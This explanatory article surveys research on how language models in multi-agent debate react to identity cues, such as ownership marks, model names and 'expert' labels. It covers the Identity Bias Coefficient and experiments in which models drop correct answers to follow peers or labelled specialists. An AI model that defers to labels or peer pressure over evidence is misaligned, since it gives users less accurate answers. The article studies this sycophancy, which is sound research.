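# Identity, authority and anonymity effects when language models deliberate together

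## What does one model see of another when several deliberate?

Multi-agent debate is a technique for getting better answers from large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Several models work on the same question, read one another's answers and may revise their own before the group settles on a result. Researchers call each running instance of a model an agent. Although the technique is called debate, "deliberation" would be a better word for most such systems, since the agents do not have to take opposing sides.

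Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set the standard form of debate, in which three copies of one model exchange answers over two rounds. Their groups solved 81.8% of a set of arithmetic problems, against 67.0% for one copy alone and 69.0% for a majority vote among copies that never read one another's answers. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, later found that on three small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), debate beat a plain vote over the agents' first answers by at most 1.2 percentage points. Unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than among agents that reconsidered without reading other agents' answers. An agent that reads its peers' answers may be learning from them or merely giving way to them, and which happens may depend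 partly on who the peers appear to be.

### A debate, step by step

Du and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Each face of a cube has a positive whole number, and each corner has the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there. The corner numbers add up to 1001. The task is to find the sum of the face numbers from the options (A) 18, (B) 13, (C) 1001 and (D) 31. The answer is D. If the pairs of opposite faces are a and a′, b and b′, and c and c′, the eight corner products add up to (a + a′)(b + b′)(c + c′). The only way to write 1001 as a product of three whole numbers above 1 is 7 × 11 × 13, so the face numbers add up to 7 + 11 + 13 = 31.

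Three agents first answer on their own. In the illustration, agent 1 chose A, agent 2 chose C and agent 3 chose D, so a vote then would have tied three ways. Copies of one model can disagree because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so two runs can take different lines of reasoning.

Next, a controlling program copies the replies into a new input for each agent. An agent has no other access to its peers: whatever it can know about them is in that text. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, print the wording they used for this step. Fitted to the cube question, the input for agent 1 looks roughly like this:

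> *The cube question with its four options*
>
> This was your most recent opinion:
> *agent 1's earlier reasoning, ending in A*
>
> Based on the following other agents' opinions:
> Agent Opinion 1: *agent 2's reasoning, ending in C*
> Agent Opinion 2: *agent 3's reasoning, ending in D*
>
> *Instructions to consider these opinions, reason briefly and close with one letter*

Each agent then writes a new reply. In the illustration, all three chose D this time. The program can repeat the exchange for as many rounds as the designer wants, with each agent reading the previous round's replies. After the last round, the program takes the majority answer.

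Studies differ in how many peers each agent reads. Du and colleagues let every agent read all the others, while in the main experiments of Choi and colleagues each of five agents read only one peer. Du and colleagues also noticed that prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. They described their models as fairly "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so.

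### What tells an agent who wrote an answer

An identity cue is anything in an agent's input that reveals who wrote an answer. Experimenters often insert such cues on purpose, but ordinary software also includes them when nobody has asked for them. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) describes TRUST, a working system in which three agents score political statements. When their scores differ too much, each agent receives the other two agents' scores and reasoning, along with the names of the underlying models. A fact-checking model upstream also attaches its own name. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) lists three usual routes for identity cues: the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before its task), the agents' names, and their message headers.

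The cues themselves differ a good deal in what they reveal.

- The ownership mark, such as "This was your most recent opinion", separates the reader's own answer from everyone else's. An earlier answer left standing in the chat history does the same job.
- A model or developer name, such as the "gemini-2.5-flash" that accompanies the fact-checker's output in TRUST.
- A family label, which places the author among related models from one developer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told each model which family it belonged to, and that some participants shared it while others were GPT models.
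- A role, for instance doctor or instructor. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave simulated peers first names and added a rank to some of them, as in "Jack (team leader)".
- A claimed track record. Batra and colleagues described a peer's record on similar questions as strong, poor or unknown. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, also tried the reverse, an expert introduced with the warning "but they may be wrong".
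- A fixed handle. A tag such as "Agent 2" reveals little at first, but if it stays with the same author from round to round, a reader can link that author's answers and may work out which tag is its own.
- Writing style. Length, layout and favorite phrases can point to a model even where no header names it, which is why deleting headers and shuffling the order of answers may not hide an author completely.

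The ownership mark, which tells an agent which answer is its own, should be considered separately from other cues because the best-known study of anonymity tested only that mark. Choi and colleagues removed it from a standard prompt that already contained no developer names, model families or ranks. Their results therefore concern only whether an agent knows that an answer is its own or a peer's. Finding out what happens when an agent learns that a peer is a professor or a GPT model requires other experiments.

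Which cues are informative depends on the make-up of the group. A group is homogeneous if all its agents run the same model and heterogeneous if it mixes models. Dietrich tested three homogeneous groups, each using a single model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI for every role, and one heterogeneous group that gave one role to each of the three models. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Choi and colleagues, for example, call a group heterogeneous when copies of one model play different roles, such as a doctor and a programmer, but that group is homogeneous under the definition used here.

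### Good and bad reasons to follow a peer

Deference means giving up one's own answer for a peer's, and it can be sensible. If agent 3 lays out the factorization of 1001, agent 1 can check the steps and should switch to D whoever wrote them. A peer's reliability is also evidence, even when the peer gives no argument. If an agent is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a peer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then when the two disagree, the chance that the peer is right is 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 73%. An agent that knew only these figures would do well to defer.

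By the same arithmetic, deference makes no sense when both agents run the same model with the same instructions, because neither is more reliable than the other and the chance is 50%. The words "yours" and "another agent's" then carry no information about who is right, so consistently favoring either answer is a distortion. In a mixed group, a rank or a famous name can be informative, but only if it is true and relevant to the question. Even then, an agent can give it too much weight against an argument it could have checked. Qu and colleagues draw a similar distinction, taken from the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, between using other people's answers as evidence and going along with a group because of social pressure.

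Identity bias is the extent to which an identity cue, rather than the content, causes a model to change or keep its answer. Choi and colleagues measure it for the ownership mark with an Identity Bias Coefficient (IBC), which compares how much an agent leans toward its peer with and without the mark.

One of their transcripts shows what the bias might look like. The question concerned a seven-month-old with lasting diarrhea after a gut infection. An agent had correctly chosen B, a temporary shortage of the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also concluded that milk sugar was to blame, but gave A, fructose intolerance, as its final answer. With the ownership mark, the agent repeated its case for B, mentioned the other agent's view, and switched to A. Without the mark, it kept B. The agent seems to have deferred to its peer's answer even though the peer's argument supported B. But this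 is a single pair of replies, and the models generate text partly at random, so another run could have gone differently.

A count of changed answers is even harder to interpret, because agents also change their answers for reasons unrelated to their peers' views. Qu and colleagues ran a condition in which all six simulated peers said they were unsure. The four models tested still changed 25.3% of their answers, ranging from 7.4% for Qwen2.5-7B to 44.3% for Mistral-7B. For this reason, Batra and colleagues compare every debate with a control in which the same agents reconsider the same question for the same number of rounds without seeing their peers' responses. Subtracting the control isolates the influence of the peers, but that influence still combines the effects of their arguments, their numbers and any labels they carry.

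An agent's explanation may not show why it changed its answer, because much of the reasoning it writes after reading a peer's message may justify a choice it has already made. Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer right after they had read their peers' messages, before they had written any reasoning. Among the replies in which Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer during debate, the forced answer already matched the eventual one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% for changes made in the control.

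### Harmful and beneficial revision

When a question has a known answer, researchers can at least sort the changes by their effect. A harmful revision replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and a beneficial revision replaces a wrong answer with the right one. Agents 1 and 2 both made beneficial revisions on the cube question. If agent 3 had given up D for C, that revision would have been harmful. A move from A to C is neither, because both answers are wrong.

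Qu and colleagues define the harmful rate as the share of initially right answers that end up wrong, and the beneficial rate as the share of initially wrong answers that end up right. Choi and colleagues use the terms subversion and correction, and they count only cases in which the peer's answer was wrong for subversion and right for correction. Rates from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

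The two rates have to be read together with the accuracy the agent started from. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the harmful rate and b the beneficial rate. Revision then changes accuracy by

(1 − a)b − ah,

which is a gain only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). Tang and Lin, who work out this condition for yes-or-no decisions, point to how demanding it is. An agent that starts at 90% has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. In one of their tests GPT-4o-mini began with 91.8% of its answers right and then met a disagreeing "expert" who supplied a short argument. It corrected 70.0% of its errors and abandoned 27.7% of its right answers. That may sound like a good trade, but accuracy fell by 19.7 points, because there were so many more right answers to lose.

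Peers can mislead a model even without rank or a famous name. In Qu and colleagues' study, the harmful rate was 15.6% when the six peers were split and 62.9% when all six backed the same wrong option. Unanimous support for the right option raised the beneficial rate less, from 32.7% to 51.5%. Part of that gap may arise because the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder, and the peers gave no reasons that could have helped.

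Harm and identity bias are also separate. An agent that accepts a plausible but faulty argument from an unnamed peer makes a harmful revision without identity bias. Identity bias can also lead to a beneficial revision, though for a poor reason, as when an agent copies a "professor" who happens to be right. To detect the bias, an experimenter has to change the peer's label while keeping its answer the same.

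### Four ways to label the same answer

Suppose a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered D to the cube question. An experimenter can show that answer to another agent with a true label ("Qwen"), no label, a false label ("Gemma", a Google model family) or a meaningless label ("Blue"). Del Giudice and colleagues used all four conditions in one study of mixed groups.

Comparing true labels with no labels shows the practical effect of disclosure, including whether it helps. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) compared teams that were told which agent had the most expertise on a problem with teams that had to find out for themselves. The difference in their performance measures how much a team loses by failing to identify its expert. True labels on their own are hard to interpret, though, because a strong model's name usually appears with a good answer, so an agent that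 follows it may have recognized a good argument rather than deferred to the name.

The condition without labels removes only the kind of label under study, so an ownership mark or a recognizable style can remain. Agents may also guess the missing identity. Soffer and colleagues suggest that their models may have assumed that unlabeled participants in a study were human.

False labels break the link between a name and the model behind it. When Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the family names, the agents formed groups around the announced names, which rules out shared writing style as the main explanation. Many experiments go further and script the peers, so there is no real peer for the label to describe. In their strictest comparison, Tang and Lin attributed the same two-sentence argument to an anonymous assistant and to one "specialized in the domain", and changed nothing else in the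 prompt. However, a scripted peer never revises its own answer in response, and experiments with false labels cannot show whether trusting the true ones would have helped.

Researchers can use meaningless labels to test whether dividing models into groups is enough to change their behavior. Soffer and colleagues assigned each model to "Group Blue" and its peers to Blue or Green, without explanation. A color has no reputation and no bearing on accuracy, so a model that treats Blue and Green answers differently cannot be making sensible use of what it knows about the models that wrote them. If the name of a real model family has a larger effect than a color in otherwise identical prompts, the difference estimates how much that name's associations add.

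## How can the effect of identity be separated from the effect of the argument?

An experimenter who scripts the peer can easily keep an answer fixed and change only its label. In a live debate, the agents write the answers themselves, so an agent may switch to the peer's answer because the peer made a good argument, because the agent was already close to choosing that answer, or because of the words "your most recent opinion".

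In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity Bias in Multi-Agent Debate via Anonymization*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) developed a measure meant to isolate the effect of those words. They ran debates with and without the ownership mark and compared how far the agents leaned toward their peers. Choi and colleagues published a later version of the paper, *When Identity Skews Debate*, in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

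### Following the peer or keeping one's answer

Suppose that agent i answered A in the last round and its only peer, agent j, answered B. Conformity is the probability that agent i now answers B, and Obstinacy is the probability that it answers A again. Both measures use only cases in which the two agents disagreed, because if both had answered A, another A from agent i could count as either following its peer or keeping its own answer. Choi and colleagues pool the disagreements across agents and questions, then estimate Conformity as the share in which the agent switched to its peer's answer and Obstinacy as the share in which it kept its own.

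Conformity and Obstinacy need not add up to 1, because an agent can also move to a third answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B (an open-weight model from OpenAI) had a Conformity of 0.359 and an Obstinacy of 0.319, so nearly a third of its replies matched neither earlier answer. Its low Conformity does not show independence, because it also rarely kept its own answers. The study therefore uses the gap, Conformity minus Obstinacy, which is positive when an agent follows its peer more often than it keeps its own answer.

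Conformity as Choi and colleagues define it has no control in which agents reconsider without seeing a peer's answer, so it includes some agents that would have switched to the peer's answer anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They had five copies of GPT-4o reconsider questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, on which the copies had disagreed. The agents changed 37.0% of their answers in the control and 46.9% when they saw their peers' bare answers. In more than half of the cases where an agent changed its answer after seeing its peers' answers, it had also changed its answer in the control. Hao and colleagues therefore speak of "strict conformity" only when an agent keeps its answer in the control but adopts a peer's answer on seeing it. This happened in 29.3% of the cases where the control answer was stable.

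### Answers as weighted votes

To work out what the gap consists of, Choi and colleagues extend a model from their earlier paper, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). The model describes each agent by a list of numbers, one for each possible answer. Each number is the agent's "belief mass" on that answer. The agent draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such sets, and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, the agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total mass.

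A larger total represents firmer beliefs. Masses of 30, 20 and 10 give the same chances as 3, 2 and 1, but the same new evidence shifts those chances less when the masses are larger.

After each round, the agent adds the answers it has read to its masses. In *Debate or Vote*, every answer counts as 1, including the agent's own previous answer. The later study replaces these equal counts with identity weights, adding w_i to the mass on the agent's own previous answer and w_j to the mass on the peer's. Choi and colleagues call an agent sycophantic if w_j is larger and self-biased if w_i is larger.

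Write b_own and b_peer for the masses on the two answers before the exchange, and T for the total mass after it. Since the chance of an answer is its share of the total,

Conformity = (b_peer + w_j) / T

Obstinacy = (b_own + w_i) / T

and subtracting the second from the first gives

gap = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_j − w_i)] / T.

The term b_peer − b_own is the belief difference, or how much the agent already favored the peer's answer over its own, and w_j − w_i is the identity bias. A single gap cannot show how much each term contributes, since an agent might often follow its peer only because it already leaned toward the peer's answers.

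This is where anonymization comes in. An agent that cannot tell which answer is its own has no basis for weighting the two differently, so the model sets w_i equal to w_j and the identity term disappears. The belief difference stays. The Identity Bias Coefficient is the gap with the mark minus the gap without it:

IBC = (w_j − w_i) / T.

The IBC is positive when the mark moved the agent toward its peer's answer and negative when it moved the agent toward its own.

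### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a belief mass of 3 on its own answer, 2 on its peer's and 1 on everything else. Its identity weights are w_i = 1 for its own answer and w_j = 4 for its peer's. In the anonymous version, both weights are 2.5, so the two answers still add a total of 5.

| | Own answer | Peer's answer | Other answers | Total | Conformity − Obstinacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
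| Before the exchange | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | |
| After it, with the mark | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 6/11 − 4/11 = 2/11 |
| After it, without the mark | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 11 | 4.5/11 − 5.5/11 = −1/11 |

The IBC is 2/11 − (−1/11) = 3/11, or about 0.27, matching the formula's (4 − 1)/11. Without the mark, this agent is slightly more likely to keep its own answer than to adopt its peer's. The mark reverses this, even though the agent's initial beliefs favored its own answer.

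The choice of 2.5 affects the result. If the agent instead gave each unlabeled answer a weight of 1, the masses would be 4, 3 and 1, the anonymous gap would be −1/8, and the IBC would be about 0.31. The formula is exact only if removing the mark leaves the combined weight of the two answers unchanged, which anonymization does not guarantee.

The coefficient also depends on how firmly the agent held its beliefs. With starting masses of 30, 20 and 10 and the same identity weights, it falls to 3/65, or about 0.05. Two models could therefore be equally partial between "mine" and "a peer's" and still get very different coefficients, because the IBC measures how far the mark changes behavior, and the mark can change behavior more when a model is unsure of its answers.

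The update depends on which answer an agent read, but not on how good the reasoning was. The subtraction can still remove the argument's effect. Suppose the peer's reasoning is persuasive enough to add 1 more to the mass on its answer, with or without the mark. The masses become 4, 7 and 1 in the marked version and 5.5, 5.5 and 1 in the anonymous one. The gaps are then 3/12 and 0, so the difference is still 3 units of mass, now out of 12. But the subtraction fails if the mark changes how much the argument counts, for example if a model draws more on reasoning that the prompt attributes to someone else. In that case, no single number can divide the influence between identity and argument. Choi and colleagues suggest that later versions of the model could let the weights depend on the quality of a response.

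In a homogeneous group, differences in argument quality should cancel out. If agents i and j are copies of the same model with the same instructions, each is equally likely to hold the better-argued answer when they disagree. Averaged over many disagreements, neither has better arguments or stronger prior beliefs, so the anonymous gap should be about zero. A large anonymous gap would therefore suggest that the sample is too small or that the prompt still treats the two answers differently.

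### What happened when the mark was gone

Choi and colleagues tested five open-weight models: GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used 198 questions from GPQA, 272 professional medicine questions from MMLU, 300 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and 300 questions from HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. In each debate, five copies of one model answered a question, and then each copy read one peer's answer. In the anonymous version, the prompt labeled the copy's own answer and the peer's answer "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2", in random order.

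The IBC after one round was as follows.

| Model | GPQA | MMLU medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 cases and was largest for Qwen 32B on the medical questions. With the ownership mark, this model took its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%, a gap of 0.608. Without the mark, it took its peer's answer in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%, a gap of 0.024. Since the peer was another copy of the same model, an agent with no preference between the two authors would be expected to split evenly.

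Both negative values come from Mistral. On GSM8K, it kept its own answer in 53.5% of disagreements and adopted its peer's in 23.3%. Removing the mark reduced its tendency to keep its own answer but did not eliminate it. Mistral's small coefficients elsewhere could mean that the mark hardly affects it, or that opposite effects on different questions cancel out in the average. The coefficient did not consistently shrink with model size, as Qwen 32B had a smaller one than Qwen 7B on three benchmarks but a larger one on medicine.

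The published table has no error bars. Its samples are also smaller than the number of questions, because only disagreements count and strong models seldom disagree on easy problems. All four rates for Qwen 32B on GSM8K are, after rounding, whole multiples of 1/55, so they may rest on as few as 55 disagreements. Each gap would then have a standard error of about 0.13, which is larger than the reported IBC of 0.092. The same model's rates on medicine are consistent with 125 disagreements, which would give a standard error of about 0.09, so a drop from 0.608 to 0.024 is far too large to be noise. The overall pattern is therefore reliable, but the smaller entries may be noise.

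Some of the anonymous gaps are also surprisingly far from zero. Llama's was −0.157 on medicine, Mistral's was −0.157 on GSM8K, and GPT-OSS-20B's was 0.111 on GSM8K. Choi and colleagues attribute leftover gaps to differences in prior belief, but those differences should average out among identical copies, so chance or a remaining asymmetry in the procedure seems a likelier explanation. Llama's gap on medicine with the mark was 0.151, so about half of its IBC of 0.307 comes from the negative gap in the anonymous run. If the true anonymous gap is zero, the identity bias is closer to 0.15.

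Choi and colleagues checked the belief model by fitting its masses and weights to three combinations of model and benchmark. With the mark, the fitted gap was 0.452 and the observed gap 0.435 for Qwen 7B on medicine, and 0.171 and 0.151 for Llama on medicine. The fit was looser for Qwen 7B on GPQA, at 0.483 against 0.392. They seem to have used the same debates for fitting and comparison, so the check shows that the belief model can describe the behavior but gives little evidence about whether it could predict new debates. The belief model is needed only to interpret the IBC as a difference in weights, not to make the before-and-after comparison.

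### Later rounds, mixed roles and more peers

If identity bias shapes the answers in one round, the next round starts from those answers. Choi and colleagues extended the measurement to a second round and found that the IBC consistently rose. They conclude that repeated interaction amplifies the bias.

Their own model does not predict this rise. Total belief mass grows with every round, so constant weights should have a smaller effect each time. In the worked example, the total goes from 11 to 16, and the IBC would fall from 3/11 to 3/16. Either the mark gains influence as a debate goes on, or the second round differs in some other way. The second round includes only pairs that disagree after an exchange, and they may be disagreeing on the questions where the agents' answers are least stable. The marked and anonymous debates have also diverged by then, so the two gaps no longer come from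 the same disagreements. The rise is therefore weaker evidence than the first-round result.

The researchers also gave the five copies different roles for the medical questions: a general assistant, a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. The IBC fell from 0.408 to 0.374 for Qwen 7B, from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen 32B and from 0.200 to 0.122 for GPT-OSS-20B. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that diverse roles reduce identity bias. That reading is doubtful for Qwen 7B, because its gap with the mark rose slightly, from 0.435 to 0.457, and its IBC fell only because the anonymous gap rose more. Anonymization still removed most of the gap in all three models, which is a firmer result.

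When an agent debates several peers, the number who disagree with it can also affect its answer. Choi and colleagues compared debates in which Qwen 7B faced one peer with debates in which four peers disagreed with it. They suggest in the main text of the published paper that identity bias can compound with more peers, but in the appendix the IBC is lower with four peers than with one on every benchmark.

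The belief model can account for both statements. With n_D disagreeing peers, n_A agreeing ones and the same weight w for each peer, what the paper calls the identity-driven term becomes

(n_D − n_A)w − w_i.

This grows with the number of opponents, but it would do so even if the agent weighted its own answer like everyone else's, because four votes outweigh one. The IBC subtracts that effect of numbers. Suppose the agent in the worked example faces four peers who all give the same rival answer. With the mark, the masses are 4, 18 and 1, and the gap is 14/23. Spreading the same total weight evenly over the five answers gives 6.4, 15.6 and 1, and a gap of 9.2/23. The IBC is then about 0.21, down from 0.27 with a single peer. The agent follows the four peers far more often than it followed one, but less of that is due to the mark.

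### What else changed along with the mark

The IBC attributes to identity the effect of everything that differs between the two prompts, but the prompts differ in answer order as well as in the ownership mark. The standard prompt always puts the agent's own answer first and the peer's last, while the anonymous prompt randomizes the order. A model that ignores labels might still pick the last answer 60% of the time and the first 40%. Its gap would be 0.2 with the standard prompt and zero with the anonymous one, so its IBC would be 0.2 even though it has no identity bias.

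The standard and anonymous prompts also differ in wording. The standard prompt presents the peer's answer as "other agents' opinions", then has an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions" and give an updated response. Read literally, this is an instruction to revise in light of the peer's answer. In the anonymous prompt, the same instruction covers both answers. Part of what the study calls sycophancy may therefore be a model following instructions.

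Small differences of this kind can matter. On the same 198 GPQA questions, Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o a fixed earlier answer and asked it to answer again. The model changed 8.8% of its answers after a neutral request and 16.7% after an explicit request to reconsider. The order in which it read its peers' answers had little effect on that benchmark. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show whether an agent's own answer loses influence by always coming before the peer's.

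A stricter control would keep the layout fixed and change only the attribution. Batra and colleagues did this for three small open-weight models by attributing the same text, byte for byte, either to the reader or to another agent. They also used a finer measure than the final answer. If X is the reader's previous answer and Y the peer's, they read off the probabilities that the model assigns to each at the moment of answering and compute

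m = log p(Y) − log p(X).

When the log-odds of the peer's answer are zero, the model is equally likely to give either answer, and each increase of about 0.69 doubles the odds of the peer's. Measuring log-odds can reveal a shift too small to change the reply. Identical text had substantially different influence depending on whom it was attributed to, so the wording of the argument cannot explain this effect of ownership.

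The direction of the effect is less certain. In *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote arguments for wrong options on 2,052 MMLU questions. In a fresh session, each model answered a question correctly and then read one of its own wrong arguments. The argument was either unattributed or came with a note that the model had produced it in an earlier session, and the prompts were otherwise identical. The note made all seven models give up correct answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) likewise reports that a model tended to keep an earlier answer when it could see that answer. This tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model of similar size. The model then gave a different answer 33.2% of the time with the earlier answer visible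 and 31.3% with it hidden.

In both of these experiments, the label "yours" made a text more influential, while in most of the debates that Choi and colleagues ran, it seemed to make an answer easier to abandon. The results do not strictly conflict, because the setups differed. Nikeghbal and colleagues compared "yours" with no attribution, and the argument they labeled opposed an answer that the model had also just given. In the overconfidence study, the label applied to a single visible answer, whereas a debating agent sees two labeled answers side by side. Still, the contrast makes it unsafe to conclude from the 18 positive coefficients that models generally trust others more than themselves. The order and wording of the standard debate prompt may have produced part of the tilt toward peers.

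It is also unclear how far the results apply to stronger models. Choi and colleagues tested five models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and newer generations have since replaced four of them. Among the three Qwen3.5 models that Nikeghbal and colleagues tested, the effect of the "yours" note shrank from 18.7 points at 4 billion parameters to 2.9 at 35 billion, although OpenAI's GPT-5.1 still showed an effect of 7.0. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) attributed the same moral position to the model itself, to the user and to another AI. The source made a large difference in older models and a much smaller one in the five newer models.

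The IBC also does not cover labels of rank or developer, which the standard prompt never contained. The roles in the mixed groups were part of each agent's private instructions, so Choi and colleagues did not test a visible title when they compared deference to doctor and assistant peers. A model with a high IBC might react differently to a peer that the prompt calls an expert.

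## Do models defer to peers described as experts or authorities?

Besides marking an answer as the model's own or a peer's, a prompt can call the peer a specialist or a team leader. Most tests of these labels script the peer's reply, so it doesn't come from a better-informed model. They measure how much the label alone can sway a model and, when the question has a known answer, whether the change improves the model's answer.

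### An objection from an assistant and from a specialist

Tang and Lin collected 1,989 yes-or-no questions, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer: 890 on medical abstracts, 299 on scientific claims and 800 on contracts. A model first answered each question alone. They then showed it the question, the excerpt and its own answer, and asked it to reconsider. The neutral prompt contained only this request. The anonymous prompt added that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and the expert prompt also described that assistant as "specialized in" medicine, science or law. The other assistant gave no reasons, and it contradicted the model whether the model was right or wrong. Since 83% to 90% of the first answers were right, the other assistant was usually wrong.

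All three prompts branch from the same first answer, so the gap between the anonymous and expert prompts estimates what the label does.

| Model | Reversed after neutral prompt | After anonymous objection | After expert objection | Label's effect on accuracy (points) | Total accuracy change after expert objection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.4% | 11.5% | 18.4% | −5.2 | −11.0 |
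| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.6% | 21.1% | 23.7% | +0.3 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.5% | 13.4% | 11.5% | +2.4 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 18.1% | 23.4% | −3.8 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | 13.0% | 18.0% | −0.9 | −1.9 |

The label made four of the five models reverse more often, but extra reversals did not always mean extra errors. Claude Sonnet 4 lost the most accuracy, but the label contributed almost nothing to that loss, because an anonymous objection lowered its accuracy about as much. The label mattered more for Llama. Llama's rates imply that an anonymous objection raised its accuracy by more than a percentage point, since it corrected 57.7% of its errors and abandoned only 10.1% of its right answers. With the label, it abandoned 15.5% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell overall.

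The direction of the effect can also depend on the subject. With the contract questions excluded, the label made Claude Sonnet 4 reverse 2.5 points less often and raised its accuracy by 3.5 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash also reversed less often under the label, and Tang and Lin suggest that the mention of a specialist may have prompted it to reread the excerpt.

For the two open-weight models, Tang and Lin also scored how strongly each leaned toward "yes" or "no". On a logarithmic scale, Llama's score moved toward the objector by 0.17 after the neutral prompt, 1.15 after an anonymous objection and 1.68 after an expert's. Most of this shift came from the objection itself, and the expert label added a smaller amount.

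Tang and Lin padded these prompts with filler, such as a request to take a moment over the excerpt, to make them the same length. The amount of filler differed between conditions, so the label was not quite the only difference.

### The same argument under two names

In their strictest comparison, both sources give the same two-sentence argument, with no filler. GPT-4o-mini wrote the arguments in advance. The table compares this test with the one using bare answers, for seven models on a smaller pool of questions.

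| Model | Label's effect on reversals, bare answer (points) | Label's effect on reversals, identical argument (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 | +4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.4 | +5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.2 | +4.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | +6.8 | +2.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | +2.8 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.8 | +2.4 |

When the arguments were identical, the effect was statistically significant for each of the three older models but for none of the four newer ones individually. The estimates for the newer models are all positive, though, and together they give an effect of 2.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 3.3), or one extra reversal in every fifty questions. Accuracy fell in all seven models, by 1.2 to 4.8 points, but the loss was clearly more than noise only for GPT-4o-mini.

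GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, looks much more deferential in the first column than in the second. When the source gave only an answer, 17 of 250 questions produced a reversal only with the expert label, and no question produced one only with the anonymous label. Tang and Lin also tested an uninformative description, an assistant "queried in a separate session earlier today". GPT-5.6-terra reversed 6.8% of its answers for the anonymous source, 10.0% for the one queried earlier and 13.6% for the expert. Roughly half of the 6.8-point gap between the anonymous source and the expert was therefore a reaction to being told anything about the source, rather than to expertise.

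Claude Opus 4.8 rarely reversed on bare answers. It reversed on one question only under the expert label and on three only under the anonymous label, too few to show an effect in either direction. It was the only model whose accuracy did not fall after an expert's objection, but it corrected only four errors and made three new ones. The 2.4-point effect with identical arguments is borderline (p = 0.07).

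The label mattered for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash only once the source gave reasons. One guess is that a title can change only answers that the model is already close to changing, and an argument brings many more answers to that point. In the padded version, adding an argument to the expert's objection raised Claude Sonnet 4's reversals from 7.8% to 32.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4.6% to 17.3%. The argument made no significant difference for the four newer models. Among the older models, two sentences of argument changed far more answers than the word "specialized" did.

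In the run with the newer models, the prompt did not show the model its own earlier answer, so a reversal means the model contradicted an answer it had given in a separate session. The small pooled effect therefore cannot come from the ownership mark.

### "But they may be wrong"

Tang and Lin then varied how the label described the source's reliability. In one version, they added "but they may be wrong" to the description of the specialist. In another, they wrote that the specialist had answered similar questions correctly in the past. The source again gave a bare answer, and they padded the prompts.

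| Model | Anonymous | Expert who may be wrong | Expert | Expert with track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.0% | 2.2% | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 6.8% | 9.2% | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 5.2% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% |

Of the three experts, all five models reversed least for the fallible one and most for the one with a track record. The warning reduced reversals significantly for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the track record increased them significantly only for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.5. The models thus seem to treat the label at least partly as information about reliability.

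The sizes of these effects are harder to defend. Any source may be wrong, so saying so adds almost no information, yet in four of the five models the warning left a specialist with less influence than an anonymous assistant. A human reader might also take such a warning as a hint that the writer has doubts. Even so, a few words of introduction changed Claude Sonnet 4's reversal rate more than fivefold while the evidence stayed the same.

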